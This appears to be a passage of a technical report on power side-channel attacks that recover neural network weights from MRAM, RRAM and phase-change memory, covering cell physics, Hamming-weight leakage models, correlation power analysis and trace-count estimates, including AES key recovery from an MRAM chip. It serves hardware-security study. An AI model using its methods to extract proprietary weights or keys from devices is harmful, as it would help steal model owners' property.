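# Recovering neural network weights from the currents of non-volatile memory and memristor arrays

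## How non-volatile memory holds a network's weights, and what a side-channel attacker sees

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on a large set of numbers, its weights. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and one more number, the bias, and passes the result to the next layer. Training sets the weights, which then normally stay fixed, so the chip that runs the network only reads them. Some chips keep them in non-volatile memory, which retains data without power, and several newer kinds of that memory store each bit as a high or low electrical resistance. At a given voltage, a lower resistance draws more current, so the current flowing into the chip varies with the stored data. Someone who measures that current learns something about the weights without permission to read them. This is a side-channel attack, which uses a physical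 by-product of computation, such as supply current, to learn about secret data. How much of a network an observer can recover depends on the type of memory, how the chip uses it, and what the observer already knows.

Owners want to keep a network's weights secret because the weights are what they paid for in training. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a systematic review of physical attacks on neural networks, point out that a competitor may lack both the proprietary training data and the expertise to train an equivalent model. Lillis, Cohen Hoffing and Burleson (2023), in *Survey of Security Issues in Memristor-based Machine Learning Accelerators for RF Analysis*, cite a forecast that training one model could cost $500 million by 2030, which they see as a massive incentive to steal. That figure applies only to the very largest models, which are stored in other kinds of memory.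 The value of a small network in a sensor lies in the data and labour behind it or, in the military radio receivers that Lillis and colleagues also discuss, in national security.

### Four memories that store a bit as a resistance

Magnetic RAM (MRAM) stores a bit in a magnetic tunnel junction, which is two magnetic layers with a thin insulator between them. One layer has a fixed magnetic direction, and the other, called the free layer, can flip. The junction has low resistance when the two directions are parallel and high resistance when they are antiparallel. Older MRAM flips the free layer with a magnetic field from nearby wires, whereas spin-transfer-torque MRAM (STT-MRAM) flips it with a current through the junction.

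Resistive RAM (RRAM or ReRAM) has an oxide between two electrodes, and a voltage forms or breaks a conducting filament in the oxide. RRAM is the usual example of a memristor, a two-terminal device with a programmable resistance that persists. Phase-change memory (PCM) uses heat from a current to switch a small volume of material between a crystalline state, which conducts well, and an amorphous state, which conducts poorly.

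These devices rely on very different physics for writing, but they are all read in nearly the same way. *Comprehensive Study of Security and Privacy of Emerging Non-Volatile Memories* (Khan and Ghosh, 2021) describes the same step for all four, in which the circuit applies a small voltage and senses the resistance. The current that a cell draws during this step is called its read current. Because all four devices draw one, a single theory of side channels can cover both a magnetic junction and an oxide filament.

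Flash, the older non-volatile memory, traps charge on an insulated gate. *Understanding the Security Landscape of Embedded Non-Volatile Memories* (Tisha and Guin, 2025) reports that charge-storing cells still predominate in embedded devices. But conventional flash does not fit into advanced FinFET processes, the transistor technology of recent chip generations, according to *Siracusa* (Prasad, Scherer and colleagues, 2023). Manufacturers can use MRAM in these processes because they can build it in the wiring layers above the transistors. MRAM reads about as fast as ordinary on-chip memory (SRAM) and is significantly denser.

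### Reading the weights out, or computing where they lie

A chip can use such memory for a network in two quite different ways, and the supply current depends on different things in each.

In the more conventional design, the memory only stores the weights, as binary numbers, and the accelerator fetches them word by word into digital multipliers. A well-documented example is Siracusa, a 16 nm research chip that ETH Zürich, the University of Bologna and Meta built for extended-reality glasses. It has 4 MiB of STT-MRAM reserved for weights of 2 to 8 bits each. The accelerator reads them through a 256-bit port, so one transfer carries 32 weights at 8 bits each. Prasad and colleagues call this "at-memory" computing, to distinguish it from computing inside the memory.

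Because that port is many bits wide, many cells conduct together, and an attacker sees only the combined current of a group of bits. Timing is more helpful, because a network usually fetches its weights in the same order on every run. Prasad and colleagues use that regularity to load blocks of weights ahead of time, and an attacker could use it to work out which weights the network is reading at a given moment.

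The other design, called compute-in-memory or in-memory computing, avoids fetching the weights by computing where they are stored. It uses a crossbar, a grid of cells at the crossings of row wires and column wires. Each weight is stored as a conductance, the inverse of a resistance, and each input is applied as a voltage on a row. A cell then passes a current equal to voltage times conductance, and the column wire adds up the currents of its cells. One column thus produces a neuron's weighted sum in a single step, and an analog-to-digital converter (ADC) turns the current into a number. The cells may have only two states, as in *ARMOR-IMC* (2026), which simulates arrays with cells of 5 and 15 kilohms. *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* (Sorrentino, Picek and colleagues, 2026) notes that memristors can take multiple resistance states, which lets a single device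 represent a graded weight.

Sapui's 2026 doctoral thesis from Karlsruhe, *Physical Security of Emerging AI Hardware Accelerators*, argues that a crossbar's information leakage is inseparable from its computation, even though no weight travels over a bus, because the supply current is a direct analogue function of the weights. The current also depends on the inputs, so an attacker who chooses the inputs also chooses how strongly each row of weights contributes. In a word-by-word design, by contrast, the read current of a stored weight is the same whatever input the network is processing.

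Some unrelated machines have similar names. *SCARE* (2020) attacks resistive arrays that carry out Boolean logic, where the secret is the function that the array computes. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) lists processing-in-memory products, such as Samsung's HBM-PIM, that place small digital processors on chips of ordinary volatile memory.

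### What the attacker has, and what the attacker lacks

The attacker typically has the device, or can at least get close to it, and connects an oscilloscope to the supply line. *PowerGAN* (2023), an attack on compute-in-memory chips that targets the user's inputs rather than the weights, assumes that the attacker can at best measure a single tile, a block of many cells, and cannot access individual RRAM cells. The power-delivery network (the wiring, package and capacitors that feed the circuit) also smooths the current before it reaches the probe.

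In the studies of weight recovery that Horváth and colleagues review, the attacker knows the dimensions and values of the inputs, and in some studies also the hardware design. All of the methods require the network's architecture (the types, sizes and connections of its layers), which the attacker either knows from the start or extracts in an earlier step. Two general assumptions favor the attacker even more: the attacker owns a second device identical to the victim's, and the victim's device has no countermeasures. Assuming a second device is reasonable for a microcontroller that any distributor sells, but much less so for a custom chip found only in its maker's own products. Horváth and colleagues illustrate physical access with a hypothetical hospital employee who attaches an electromagnetic probe to a portable ultrasound machine.

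The attacker does not have permission to read the memory. In many compute-in-memory designs nobody does, because the on-chip readout prevents a direct dump of the weights. Sapui observes that this protection can help the attacker. The weights are fixed physical states of particular cells, so the attacker can repeat the same input N times and average the measurements. Random noise then shrinks roughly as 1/√N, to about a tenth after a hundred repetitions. *ARMOR-IMC* also names stationary weights and deterministic execution as the features that raise the risk for in-memory computing.

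The usual labels for attackers are not much help here, so it is safer to ask what a given attacker can measure and already knows. Lillis and colleagues use "white box" for an attacker who can read the conductance of each memristor and so has no need to measure current. Sapui uses the same label for a laboratory attacker with full physical possession of the device. Sorrentino and colleagues reserve "grey box" for someone who knows, for example, the hardware specification but not the model's parameters, which is closest to the attacker in most power studies.

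Direct probing is more invasive than a side-channel attack because the attacker opens the package and touches the circuit. Non-volatility makes probing more worrying, since the weights remain when the power is off. Rahman and Burleson (2025), in *Integrated Security Mechanisms for Weight Protection in Memristive Crossbar Arrays*, start from the risk that an adversary extracts stored weights from compromised hardware. In fault injection, the attacker disturbs the chip, for example with a dip in the supply voltage, and studies the resulting errors. A side-channel attacker does not disturb the chip's normal operation, but may choose its inputs.

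An attacker can also copy a model through its outputs, without any hardware, by sending many queries, collecting the answers and building a substitute that gives similar ones. The owner can limit queries or return less detailed answers, but neither measure changes the current in the supply line, and Horváth and colleagues warn that guarantees from defences against software attacks may not hold against physical ones. The power attacker also wants the stored weights themselves, rather than just a model that behaves similarly.

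### The vocabulary of side channels

A trace is one recording of supply current or power over time during an operation, such as the few microseconds a chip takes to evaluate one layer. To connect a trace with data, the attacker needs a leakage model, which is a rule for predicting power use from data. The two most common leakage models base this prediction on a count of bits.

- The Hamming weight of a binary word is the number of ones in it: 01101001 has a Hamming weight of 4.
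- The Hamming distance between two words is the number of bits in which they differ: 01101001 and 01001011 have a Hamming distance of 2.

Hamming weight suits a memory read, because each cell draws a current that depends on its state, while Hamming distance suits a write or a register update, where the circuit uses energy on the bits that change. Sapui objects that neither rule describes an analogue crossbar, where the current varies continuously with the input voltages and the conductances, so the attacker has to predict the analogue sum.

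Correlation power analysis uses such a rule to recover a secret. The attacker records traces for many known inputs, guesses a small part of the secret, predicts the power use that would follow from the guess, and calculates how closely the predictions correlate with the traces. An 8-bit weight allows 256 guesses, and the right one should correlate best. Testing the secret in small parts greatly reduces the number of guesses. Khan and Ghosh give the example of a 128-bit cryptographic key, which has 2¹²⁸ possible values but takes only 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses if the attacker can test one byte at a time.

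The number of traces to disclosure is how many traces the attacker needs before the correct guess stands out. Sapui estimates it as z²/ρ², where ρ is the correlation of the correct guess and z reflects the confidence required. With z = 4, a correlation of 0.1 requires about 1,600 traces and a correlation of 0.05 about 6,400, so halving the correlation quadruples the number of traces.

In a profiling attack, the attacker first learns what traces known values produce on a similar device, then uses them to classify the victim's traces. For example, the attacker could write each value from 0 to 255 into their own copy of the chip, record the current each time, and look for the closest match to the victim's recordings. In *SCARE*, the attacker can learn the traces from well-calibrated simulations or from test chips with known functions.

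"Leakage" has two senses in this field. It can mean unwanted current through idle devices, which is a problem in conventional SRAM and DRAM, or information that escapes through a side channel. Khan and Ghosh use both senses in the same article, where they credit the new memories with zero leakage power but list leakage of information among the memories' weaknesses. This report uses "leakage" for the information and "leakage current" for the unwanted current.

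A chip can also fail a leakage test without revealing any usable weights. One common test, Welch's t-test, compares traces for a fixed input with traces for random inputs. The chip fails if the t-value is above 4.5 or below −4.5, which by convention counts as proof that the two sets differ.

### Which systems keep weights in such memory

Some small devices that store network weights in non-volatile memory are on sale. The clearest example is the RA8P1, a Renesas microcontroller with a neural accelerator. The announcement *Renesas Sets New MCU Performance Bar with 1-GHz RA8P1 Devices*, posted by the Edge AI and Vision Alliance, says the chip's 1 MB of MRAM is for application code and for model weights or graphics, with external memory for larger models. TechInsights' *Renesas RA8P1 Integrates MRAM, Elevating Edge AI* (2025) calls embedded MRAM of up to 1 MB a first in this class of microcontroller.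 Arm's device page, *R7KA8P1BF*, lists 2 MB of SRAM alongside the MRAM.

If the software copies the weights to that SRAM at start-up, the MRAM reads happen once and not at every inference, so an attacker has fewer of them to measure. All About Circuits reports that the accelerator draws on both memories and supports compressed weights. If the weights are compressed, a word from the MRAM may be a fragment of compressed code, and an attacker could learn little about any one weight from its Hamming weight. According to the same article, the accelerator performs 256 digital multiplications per cycle, so the RA8P1 belongs with Siracusa among the word-by-word designs.

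Nordic Semiconductor's *nRF54LM20A* datasheet lists 2,036 KB of resistive RAM (RRAM), 512 KB of RAM and a neural accelerator called Axon for the related nRF54LM20B, a Bluetooth chip. Nordic Semiconductor (2026) announced the chip's broad availability in March. The RAM loses its contents at power-off, so a model stored on the chip is presumably in the RRAM. The datasheet lists side-channel protection as a feature of the cryptographic engine. Such protection guards keys during encryption and does not by itself cover the reads that feed a neural accelerator. RRAM is also no longer exotic. TechInsights' *Summary* of its analysis of an earlier Nordic chip, the nRF54L15, found 12 megabits of RRAM made in a 22 nm process by TSMC, the contract chip manufacturer.

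Security research on crossbars relies more on simulation. Rahman and Burleson evaluate their protection in simulated 45, 22 and 7 nm technology, *ARMOR-IMC* maps trained weights onto a simulated array, and Sapui's analysis of compute-in-memory is also a simulation. None of these three studies measured a working crossbar, although Lillis and colleagues cite several that run or train networks.

The largest models run on datacentre GPUs and Google's TPUs, which keep the weights in high-bandwidth memory. Ma and Patterson describe this memory as stacks of DRAM next to the processor. DRAM holds a bit as charge on a capacitor and loses it without power. *FLINT* (2026) puts the capacity of recent high-end GPUs at 80 to 192 GB per package and notes that large models have to spread their weights over several packages. 192 GB is roughly a hundred thousand times the RRAM capacity of the Nordic chip.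 GPUs also have side channels, but these don't depend on the difference between high and low cell resistance.

High-bandwidth flash, which SanDisk first proposed and Ma and Patterson recommend, may change this in part. It would stack flash chips the way high-bandwidth memory stacks its chips, and offer about ten times the capacity. Flash wears out with repeated writing, but weights do not change during inference, so they would suit it. It is still a proposal, and Son, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring High-Bandwidth Flash for Modern LLM Inference*, call its benefits and challenges largely uninvestigated. If it is adopted, very large models will be stored in non-volatile memory, but the cells will store charge, each read will return thousands of bytes, and the hardware will be in a guarded building. Findings about MRAM and RRAM would not apply to it without new measurements.

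Side-channel attacks on neural networks and the security of non-volatile memory have only recently been studied together, and the surveys reflect this. Horváth and colleagues list 27 physical attacks on neural networks, all on CPUs, GPUs or FPGAs (chips with reconfigurable logic) and none on resistive memory. Khan and Ghosh cover the memories thoroughly, but their worked example of a side-channel attack recovers a cryptographic key. Tisha and Guin extend that kind of survey to 2025. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025) covers encryption, cloud FPGAs and neural networks. The surveys closest to the question of weights in resistive cells are by Lillis and colleagues, on memristor accelerators, and by Sorrentino and colleagues, on brain-inspired hardware. Sorrentino and colleagues also sort studies by whether they rest on simulation or on a physical device.

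## Why a stored zero and a stored one draw different currents

When a chip reads a resistive cell, an access transistor connects the cell to the array's wiring. Ohm's law then gives the current at the read voltage V:

I = V / (R_access + R_cell)

R_cell is the resistance of the storage element, which depends on the stored bit. R_access is the resistance of the rest of the path, mainly the transistor and the wires, and does not depend on the bit. Sapui uses this formula for both STT-MRAM and resistive RAM, with different values for R_cell.

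For a magnetic tunnel junction, engineers express the difference between the two states as the tunnel magnetoresistance ratio, or TMR:

TMR = (R_AP − R_P) / R_P

R_P and R_AP are the resistances of the parallel and antiparallel states. A TMR of 100% means that R_AP is twice R_P.

### A worked example

Sapui simulates a junction with a radius of 20 nm, a TMR of 150% and a resistance-area product of 7.5 Ω·µm². The last figure is the resistance that a junction of one square micrometre would have, and a smaller junction has proportionally more. So:

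- The area is π × (0.020 µm)² ≈ 0.00126 µm².
- R_P is 7.5 / 0.00126 ≈ 6.0 kΩ.
- R_AP is 2.5 × R_P ≈ 14.9 kΩ.

These values are plausible. Rathi, Naeimi and Ghosh (2016), in *Side Channel Attacks on STTRAM and Low-Overhead Countermeasures*, give a range of 5 to 10 kΩ for the two states. Sapui's antiparallel value is above that range because resistances of 5 and 10 kΩ give a TMR of only 100%.

The current also depends on the read voltage and the resistance of the access path, which consists of the transistor and wires. With an access resistance of 2 kΩ and a read voltage of 0.1 V (illustrative values, not Sapui's), the parallel cell draws 0.1 V / 8.0 kΩ ≈ 12.6 µA and the antiparallel cell 0.1 V / 16.9 kΩ ≈ 5.9 µA, a gap of about 6.6 µA. Without the access resistance the gap would be about 10 µA, so the transistor and wires reduce the signal by about a third for both the designer and the observer.

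The state that draws 12.6 µA can represent either a zero or a one, depending on the convention. Rathi and colleagues label the antiparallel state "1", so a stored one draws less current than a stored zero. *Computing in Memory with Spin-Transfer Torque Magnetic RAM* (2017) uses the opposite labels. The choice of labels gives no protection, because an attacker who guesses the convention wrong gets the same correlation with the opposite sign.

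The same formula applies to resistive RAM and phase-change memory, which each have a low-resistance and a high-resistance state. *Comprehensive Study of Side-Channel Attack on Emerging Non-Volatile Memories* (2021) simulates both with the low-resistance state representing zero, and finds that cells of both types draw more current when they hold a zero.

The example describes an ordinary memory read, in which V is fixed. Khan and Ghosh (2020), in *Assuring Security and Reliability of Emerging Non-Volatile Memories*, warn that attack models built for memory may not apply to in-memory computing, where V varies with the network's input.

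### Why designers want a large gap

During a read, a sense amplifier compares the cell with a reference and outputs a zero or a one. *Approximate MRAM* (2021) describes this for a magnetic memory, where the reference is a resistance between those of the two states. In the worked example, a reference current halfway between the two cell currents would be 9.2 µA, leaving a margin of 3.3 µA on each side. If the cell current or the reference shifts toward the other by more than this margin, the amplifier outputs the wrong bit.

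*A Read Margin Enhancement Circuit with Dynamic Bias Optimization for MRAM* (2023) describes small TMR as a major challenge for reading MRAM. The table shows how a higher TMR would affect the example cell if R_P, the access path and the voltage stayed the same.

| TMR | Parallel current | Antiparallel current | Gap | Margin on each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.6 µA | 9.1 µA | 3.4 µA | 1.7 µA |
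| 100% | 12.6 µA | 7.2 µA | 5.4 µA | 2.7 µA |
| 150% | 12.6 µA | 5.9 µA | 6.6 µA | 3.3 µA |
| 200% | 12.6 µA | 5.0 µA | 7.5 µA | 3.8 µA |

A higher TMR makes reads more robust, but it also helps the observer, and Rathi and colleagues say it is bad for data privacy. The trace formula z²/ρ² gives a rough estimate of the effect. If the noise is constant and much larger than the signal, the correlation ρ is proportional to the gap between the two currents, so raising the TMR from 50% to 200% would cut the number of traces needed to about a fifth.

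A designer could also raise the read voltage, which in the simple formula increases the gap in proportion. But too much current through an STT-MRAM junction can flip the bit during the read, and the junction's resistance changes with voltage. The 2023 MRAM paper therefore proposes a circuit that continually adjusts the read voltage to the value that gives the largest margin. If the memory senses current, this adjustment would also keep the observer's signal close to its maximum.

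A designer probably can't pick a gap that is large enough for the sense amplifier but too small for an attacker, because the memory has to get the bit right on a single read, while an attacker can repeat the measurement. *Survey on STT-MRAM Testing* (2020) gives a typical target failure probability for the memory of about one in a billion. Suppose the noise at the attacker's probe is 66 µA, ten times the gap in the example. One read would be useless, but averaging 400 identical reads would cut the noise to about 3.3 µA, half the gap. The attacker has problems that the sense amplifier doesn't have, above all the many other cells that conduct at the same time. Still, lowering the TMR would make the memory unusable long before it defeated averaging. Balanced cells avoid this conflict by keeping the total current equal for both bits while still giving the sense amplifier a difference to detect.

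### Write currents

Writing takes much more current than reading. Rathi and colleagues put it at 100 to 150 µA for an STT-MRAM cell, roughly ten times the read currents in the example. The usual write circuit applies a constant voltage, so the current follows the cell's resistance, and the resistance changes partway through if the bit flips. With "1" as the high-resistance state, the four possible writes look like this:

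| Old bit → new bit | Current at the start | Current at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 → 0 | high | high |
| 0 → 1 | high | low |
| 1 → 0 | low | high |
| 1 → 1 | low | low |

One waveform therefore contains the old data, the transition and the new data. Rathi and colleagues simulate a 4-bit write that finishes after 800 picoseconds, but the circuit keeps the cells connected for longer in case some switch slowly. An observer with fast enough equipment can read the old value from the current before the flip and the new value from the current after it. Updating a neural network could thus expose bits of both the old model and the new one.

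The 2021 side-channel study finds the same three phases in resistive RAM. For STT-MRAM, it subtracts the current at the start of a write from the current at the end and treats the result as a measure of Hamming distance. That is questionable on these waveforms because a 0 → 1 flip lowers the current and a 1 → 0 flip raises it, so one flip of each kind in the same word would cancel. The number of 1 → 0 flips minus the number of 0 → 1 flips fits better. The study cites an earlier attack on STT-MRAM by Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava that uses the difference between the two kinds of transition.

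In the same simulations, the write current of phase-change memory depends only on the new data, so there are two waveforms instead of four, and the attacker does not need to know what the cell held before. The table above also does not apply to older field-written MRAM, because its write current does not pass through the junction.

All of these write waveforms come from circuit simulations, with a 22 nm transistor for STT-MRAM and 65 nm transistors for the other two memories. The shapes of the waveforms are probably right because they follow directly from how the cells work, but their sizes are a poor guide to which memory is the most exposed.

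### Why reads matter more for weights

Ordinary inference only reads a chip's weights. The chip writes them when someone programs it and again when someone installs a new model, though a device that learns on-chip would write more often. An attacker who wants write traces from an inference-only chip has to measure during one of those few events, the first of which usually happens in a factory. A camera that runs its network 30 times a second reads each weight about 2.6 million times a day, if it fetches the weight from non-volatile memory once per run rather than from a copy in SRAM.

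The simulated attacks in the 2021 study also worked better overall with reads, though they recovered encryption keys, not weights. For STT-MRAM and resistive RAM, recovering the first byte of the key took fewer traces from reads than from writes, even though the write currents differ more. For phase-change memory, the number was the same. This fits the waveforms, since phase-change memory is the only type whose writes don't mix old data with new.

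### Variation between cells

Real cells don't all have the resistance that the formula assumes. Sapui models a resistive RAM cell that holds bit b as:

R(b, t) = R(b) × (1 + δ) + η(t)

The term δ is the individual device's deviation from the nominal value, and η(t) is random telegraph noise, which changes over time. Averaging repeated measurements reduces η(t) but does not change δ.

In magnetic junctions, δ comes from manufacturing. The STT-MRAM testing survey lists variation in TMR, insulating barrier thickness and the access transistors. In resistive RAM, much of it comes from the last write. *Implications of Noise in Resistive Memory on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) explains that the conducting filament varies randomly with each write, so the same cell has a different resistance each time. Since inference doesn't rewrite the weights, this variation also stays fixed while the attacker measures.

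The state of a single cell can be read despite a fair amount of variation in resistance. If the junction resistance in the worked example has a standard deviation of 10%, the parallel current varies by about 0.9 µA and the antiparallel current by about 0.5 µA, which is small compared with the 6.6 µA gap between them. But the deviations add up when many cells conduct together. For 64 cells, half of them in each state, the total current would deviate from its nominal value by about 6 µA, nearly as much as the change from one flipped bit. An attacker who relies on the absolute size of a summed current could easily be off by one bit, and averaging repeated measurements would not help.

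Variation also limits what an attacker can learn from a second chip, because its cells have different deviations. Sapui argues that variation can help the attacker too, since a fixed deviation is a stable fingerprint. That seems right if the attacker can characterise the victim's own chip, but less so if they have to practise on a different one. Variation is weak protection in either case: when Sapui simulated attacks on an in-memory encryption operation on ten differently varied chips, the number of traces needed for the three resistive memories spread by only about 7 to 11% around the average.

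Rathi and colleagues estimate that the slowest read in an 8 MB STT-MRAM array takes 3.4 times as long as the average one, and the slowest write 1.3 times as long. The read period must be long enough for the slowest cell, so a typical cell keeps conducting well after its read could have ended, which gives an observer more time to measure the current.

### Random telegraph noise

Random telegraph noise is a series of sudden jumps in resistance, usually between two levels. In resistive RAM, it occurs when defects near the filament, called traps, capture and later release electrons. In *Analysis of random telegraph noise in resistive memories*, Vasileiadis, Mavropoulis and colleagues (2025) recorded this noise in silicon nitride cells and found unstable read currents in both the high-resistance and low-resistance states.

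Noise affects the high-resistance state more. *Compact and Energy-Efficient Memristive Spiking Neuromorphic Accelerator for Bio-inspired Interception Tasks* (2026) draws on measurements of hafnium oxide devices in which the relative fluctuation grows with resistance and then levels off. This does limited harm because a high-resistance cell draws little current, so a given percentage of it is only a few microamperes. The 2024 paper on noise in resistive memory also notes that the two states remain easy to distinguish if their resistances are far enough apart.

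Averaging removes the jumps only if the measurements are spread over enough time. For one device, Vasileiadis and colleagues report a corner frequency of 985 Hz, which by their formula corresponds to a time constant of 1/(2π × 985 Hz) ≈ 0.16 milliseconds. A thousand reads at intervals of 100 nanoseconds take only 0.1 milliseconds, so many of them would find the trap in the same state, and their average would be little better than a single read. Reads from a network that runs 30 times a second are 33 milliseconds apart, so they are practically independent. Other traps can be far slower or faster.

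Simulations can easily misrepresent how read noise changes over time. The 2026 accelerator paper models it as a random value that changes every 10 nanoseconds, which may be good enough for estimating a network's accuracy. In a side-channel study, the same model would make averaging appear to reduce noise much faster than it would on the nitride device.

### Drift and temperature

Some changes are too slow to average out and too irregular to treat as a fixed property of the chip. In the filaments that Vasileiadis and colleagues measured, the level around which the current jumped also moved over time. They subtract a moving average before analysing the jumps, and an attacker who combines traces from a long session might need a similar correction. Tisha and Guin describe resistance drift in phase-change cells that store more than one bit.

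Reading a cell can itself shift its resistance. *Characterization and Mitigation of ADC Noise by Reference Tuning in RRAM-Based Compute-In-Memory* (2025) reports that the stress of reading tends to push high-resistance cells towards low resistance, while low-resistance cells hardly change. An attacker who repeats a measurement often enough could therefore reduce the difference in current they are trying to measure. Sapui considers the effect negligible if the read voltage is small and the read is short, so it probably matters only for chips that use higher voltages or longer reads.

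Temperature affects the current through all the cells together. According to Rathi and colleagues, the resistance of a magnetic junction falls as it gets hotter, so it draws more current. Tisha and Guin cite simulations by Jang and colleagues in which heating also reduces the sense margin. A hot chip would then draw more current overall but show a smaller difference between zeros and ones. Averaging does not correct for this, and if a chip warms up as it works, its currents will shift during the measurement. An attacker who has the device on a bench can let its temperature settle or hold it steady, which is harder with a device in use elsewhere. Sapui's simulations keep the temperature at 27 °C, so their trace counts leave out this source of error.

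## What the current of a memory read reveals about the stored word

A chip rarely reads one cell on its own. It reads a whole word at once, and the cells of that word draw their currents side by side from the same supply. If a cell holding a zero draws I₀ and a cell holding a one draws I₁, a word of n bits with h ones draws:

I_word = n × I₀ − h × (I₀ − I₁)

This formula depends on the data only through h, the Hamming weight of the word. For the magnetic junction in the worked example, where the high-resistance state stores a 1, the byte 00000000 draws about 100 µA. Each 1 that replaces a 0 lowers the total by 6.6 µA, so 11111111 draws about 47 µA. The bytes 00001111 and 11110000 both draw about 74 µA, because the supply wire carries only the sum of the cell currents.

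### A measurement on a commercial chip

Khan, Bhasin and colleagues tested this on a commercial Everspin MRAM chip in *Comprehensive Study of Side-Channel Attack on Emerging Non-Volatile Memories*. The chip is of the older kind, written with magnetic fields. Its data bus is 8 bits wide, so each read returns one byte.

They put a 1 Ω resistor between the chip's ground and the board's ground and recorded the voltage across it with an oscilloscope. Then they wrote each value from 0 to 255 to a fixed address and read it 20 times. A read cycle lasted 40 ns, but the chip senses its cells in the first 15 ns, so they averaged the current over only that window. The average current fell as the number of ones in the byte rose.

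The result is good evidence for the Hamming weight rule because it comes from a commercial chip and covers every possible byte. But the current may not have come from the cells alone. A change of 6.6 µA through 1 Ω produces only 6.6 µV, which is very little for a fast oscilloscope to detect. Unless this chip's cells draw far more current than the example cell, the sensing circuits around them probably contributed too. A designer who wants to remove the signal needs to know which part of the chip produces it, though an attacker does not.

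The fixed address also made the test easier than a real attack. The same eight cells held all 256 values, so differences between cells could not affect the comparison. Weights are stored at different addresses, so variation between cells adds some scatter.

### From the read current to an encryption key

The same team then used the read current to recover a key of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a cipher that scrambles a 128-bit block of data in ten rounds. They attacked the chip's read of R9, the input to the last round. That round replaces each byte of R9 using a public table, rearranges the bytes and combines each one with a byte of the round's key to give the ciphertext, which the attacker can see.

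An attacker who guesses one byte of this key can therefore calculate backwards from the ciphertext to one byte of R9 and predict its Hamming weight. Doing this for all 256 possible guesses, with a different ciphertext for every trace, is ordinary correlation power analysis. The attacker can then compute the main key from the last round's key, because the procedure that derives one from the other is public.

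The team simulated 5,000 read traces and 5,000 write traces for each of the other three memories. The table gives the number of traces that revealed the first byte of the key.

| Memory | Evidence | Read | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field-written MRAM | Commercial chip | 15 | not attacked in this study |
| STT-MRAM | Simulation | 40 | 800, or 300 after preprocessing |
| Resistive RAM | Simulation | 200 | 900 |
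| Phase-change memory | Simulation | 200 | 200 |

The attack recovered the key byte faster from the real chip than from any simulated memory because the chip reads R9 one byte at a time. The simulated memories read all 16 bytes together, so the 15 bytes the attacker isn't guessing act as noise.

One byte accounts for a sixteenth of the variation in the total current, so even with a perfect measurement, the correct guess would correlate with the current at only √(1/16) = 0.25. With ρ = 0.25 and z = 4, the formula z²/ρ² gives 256 traces. The results for resistive RAM and phase-change memory are close to this. The first byte in STT-MRAM took only 40 traces, which looks like luck, since the full 16-byte key took 400.

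The table is therefore weak evidence that STT-MRAM reads are five times as exposed as the others. Correlation does not depend on scale, so if the simulated currents simply add up, an attack should need about the same number of traces for all three memories.

The attack also assumes that the attacker can separate the memory's current from the processor's. This is simple for a stand-alone memory chip, which has its own ground pin, but in a microcontroller with built-in MRAM, the processor may share the supply. The study, which was concerned with cache memory in laptops and PCs, argues that an attacker could filter out the processor's current because it changes at a much higher frequency than the memory's. Its experiment used a stand-alone chip and did not test this filtering.

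### Why reads leaked more usefully than writes

Write currents are more asymmetric than read currents, but this gave no advantage in these simulations because the simulated traces are so precise that doubling the signal leaves its correlation with the prediction unchanged. The number of traces needed depended on how well the prediction followed the current.

The data bus normally returns to all zeros before each read, so the previous word doesn't affect the current. The attacker therefore only has to predict the Hamming weight of the word being read.

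For writes, the team used the Hamming distance, which fits the current poorly because flips from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 0 change it in opposite directions. With 2,000 raw traces of STT-MRAM writes, they recovered only 8 of the 16 key bytes. When they subtracted the current at one end of the write from the current at the other, they recovered the whole key with 1,600 traces. Khan, Bhasin and colleagues warn that the 8-byte result gives a false impression of security because the attack ignored how the memory works. The trace counts are only approximate. In their review, Khan and Ghosh report that recovering the first byte took around 600 raw write traces instead of 800.

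On real hardware, the bigger write currents would regain some of their advantage, because the measurement would include noise that doesn't grow with the signal.

### Why a weight is harder to recover than a key

Research on these memories has mostly dealt with secrets other than weights. Tisha and Guin, for example, name secret keys, login credentials and credit card information as the data at risk. If 15 traces reveal a byte of a key, a byte of a weight may still need a different number, because the chip combines a key with data that change from trace to trace but reads a weight unchanged.

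A simplified cipher shows the difference. Suppose a chip flips the bits of a secret byte wherever a known byte has a one, and the attacker can measure the Hamming weight of the result. Let the secret be 01101001, which has a Hamming weight of 4.

- With the known byte 00000001, the result is 01101000. The Hamming weight drops to 3, so the last bit of the secret is a one.
- With the known byte 00000010, the result is 01101011. The Hamming weight rises to 5, so the second-last bit is a zero.

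Six more measurements of this kind reveal the other bits. In AES the attacker usually can't choose such convenient values, but can get the same result from varied known data by using more traces.

Now suppose that the byte 01101001 is a neural network weight. The chip reads the same eight bits at every inference, so their Hamming weight is always 4. An attacker who averages a million reads removes nearly all the random noise and can be very sure that the byte contains four ones, but learns nothing more from further reads.

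Correlation power analysis does not apply to such a read. It relies on predictions that vary with the traces, but for a fixed weight each guess predicts the same current in every trace. The attacker has to interpret the absolute level of the current instead. They could calibrate the scale on a second device, or on the victim's own chip if it reads its weights one byte at a time. Thousands of different weights should then produce currents that cluster around nine levels, one for each Hamming weight from 0 to 8. Variation between cells would blur these levels, and averaging repeated reads would not remove the blur.

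### How much a Hamming weight says about a byte

Even a perfect measurement of the Hamming weight usually leaves many candidates:

| Ones in the byte | Possible values | Share of all 256 bytes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 1 each | 0.4% each |
| 1 or 7 | 8 each | 3.1% each |
| 2 or 6 | 28 each | 10.9% each |
| 3 or 5 | 56 each | 21.9% each |
| 4 | 70 | 27.3% |

The most common result is also the least informative one, since a byte with four ones has 70 possible values. Information theory expresses the average gain in bits. If p(h) is the probability of h ones, then:

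H = −Σ p(h) × log₂ p(h)

For a byte that is equally likely to have any value, H is about 2.54 bits. The other 5.46 bits remain unknown, however long the attacker measures. A layer of a thousand such one-byte weights would still have around 2⁵⁴⁵⁶ possible settings.

This is far from a copy of the network, but it could be enough to identify the network. Two unrelated random bytes have the same Hamming weight about 20% of the time, so the chance that 20 pairs all match is less than one in a hundred trillion. Someone who suspects that a product contains a particular published model could compare the model's Hamming weights with the measured currents. Even with many measurement errors, a few thousand weights should be enough to tell whether the product contains that model.

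### Small weights and their signs

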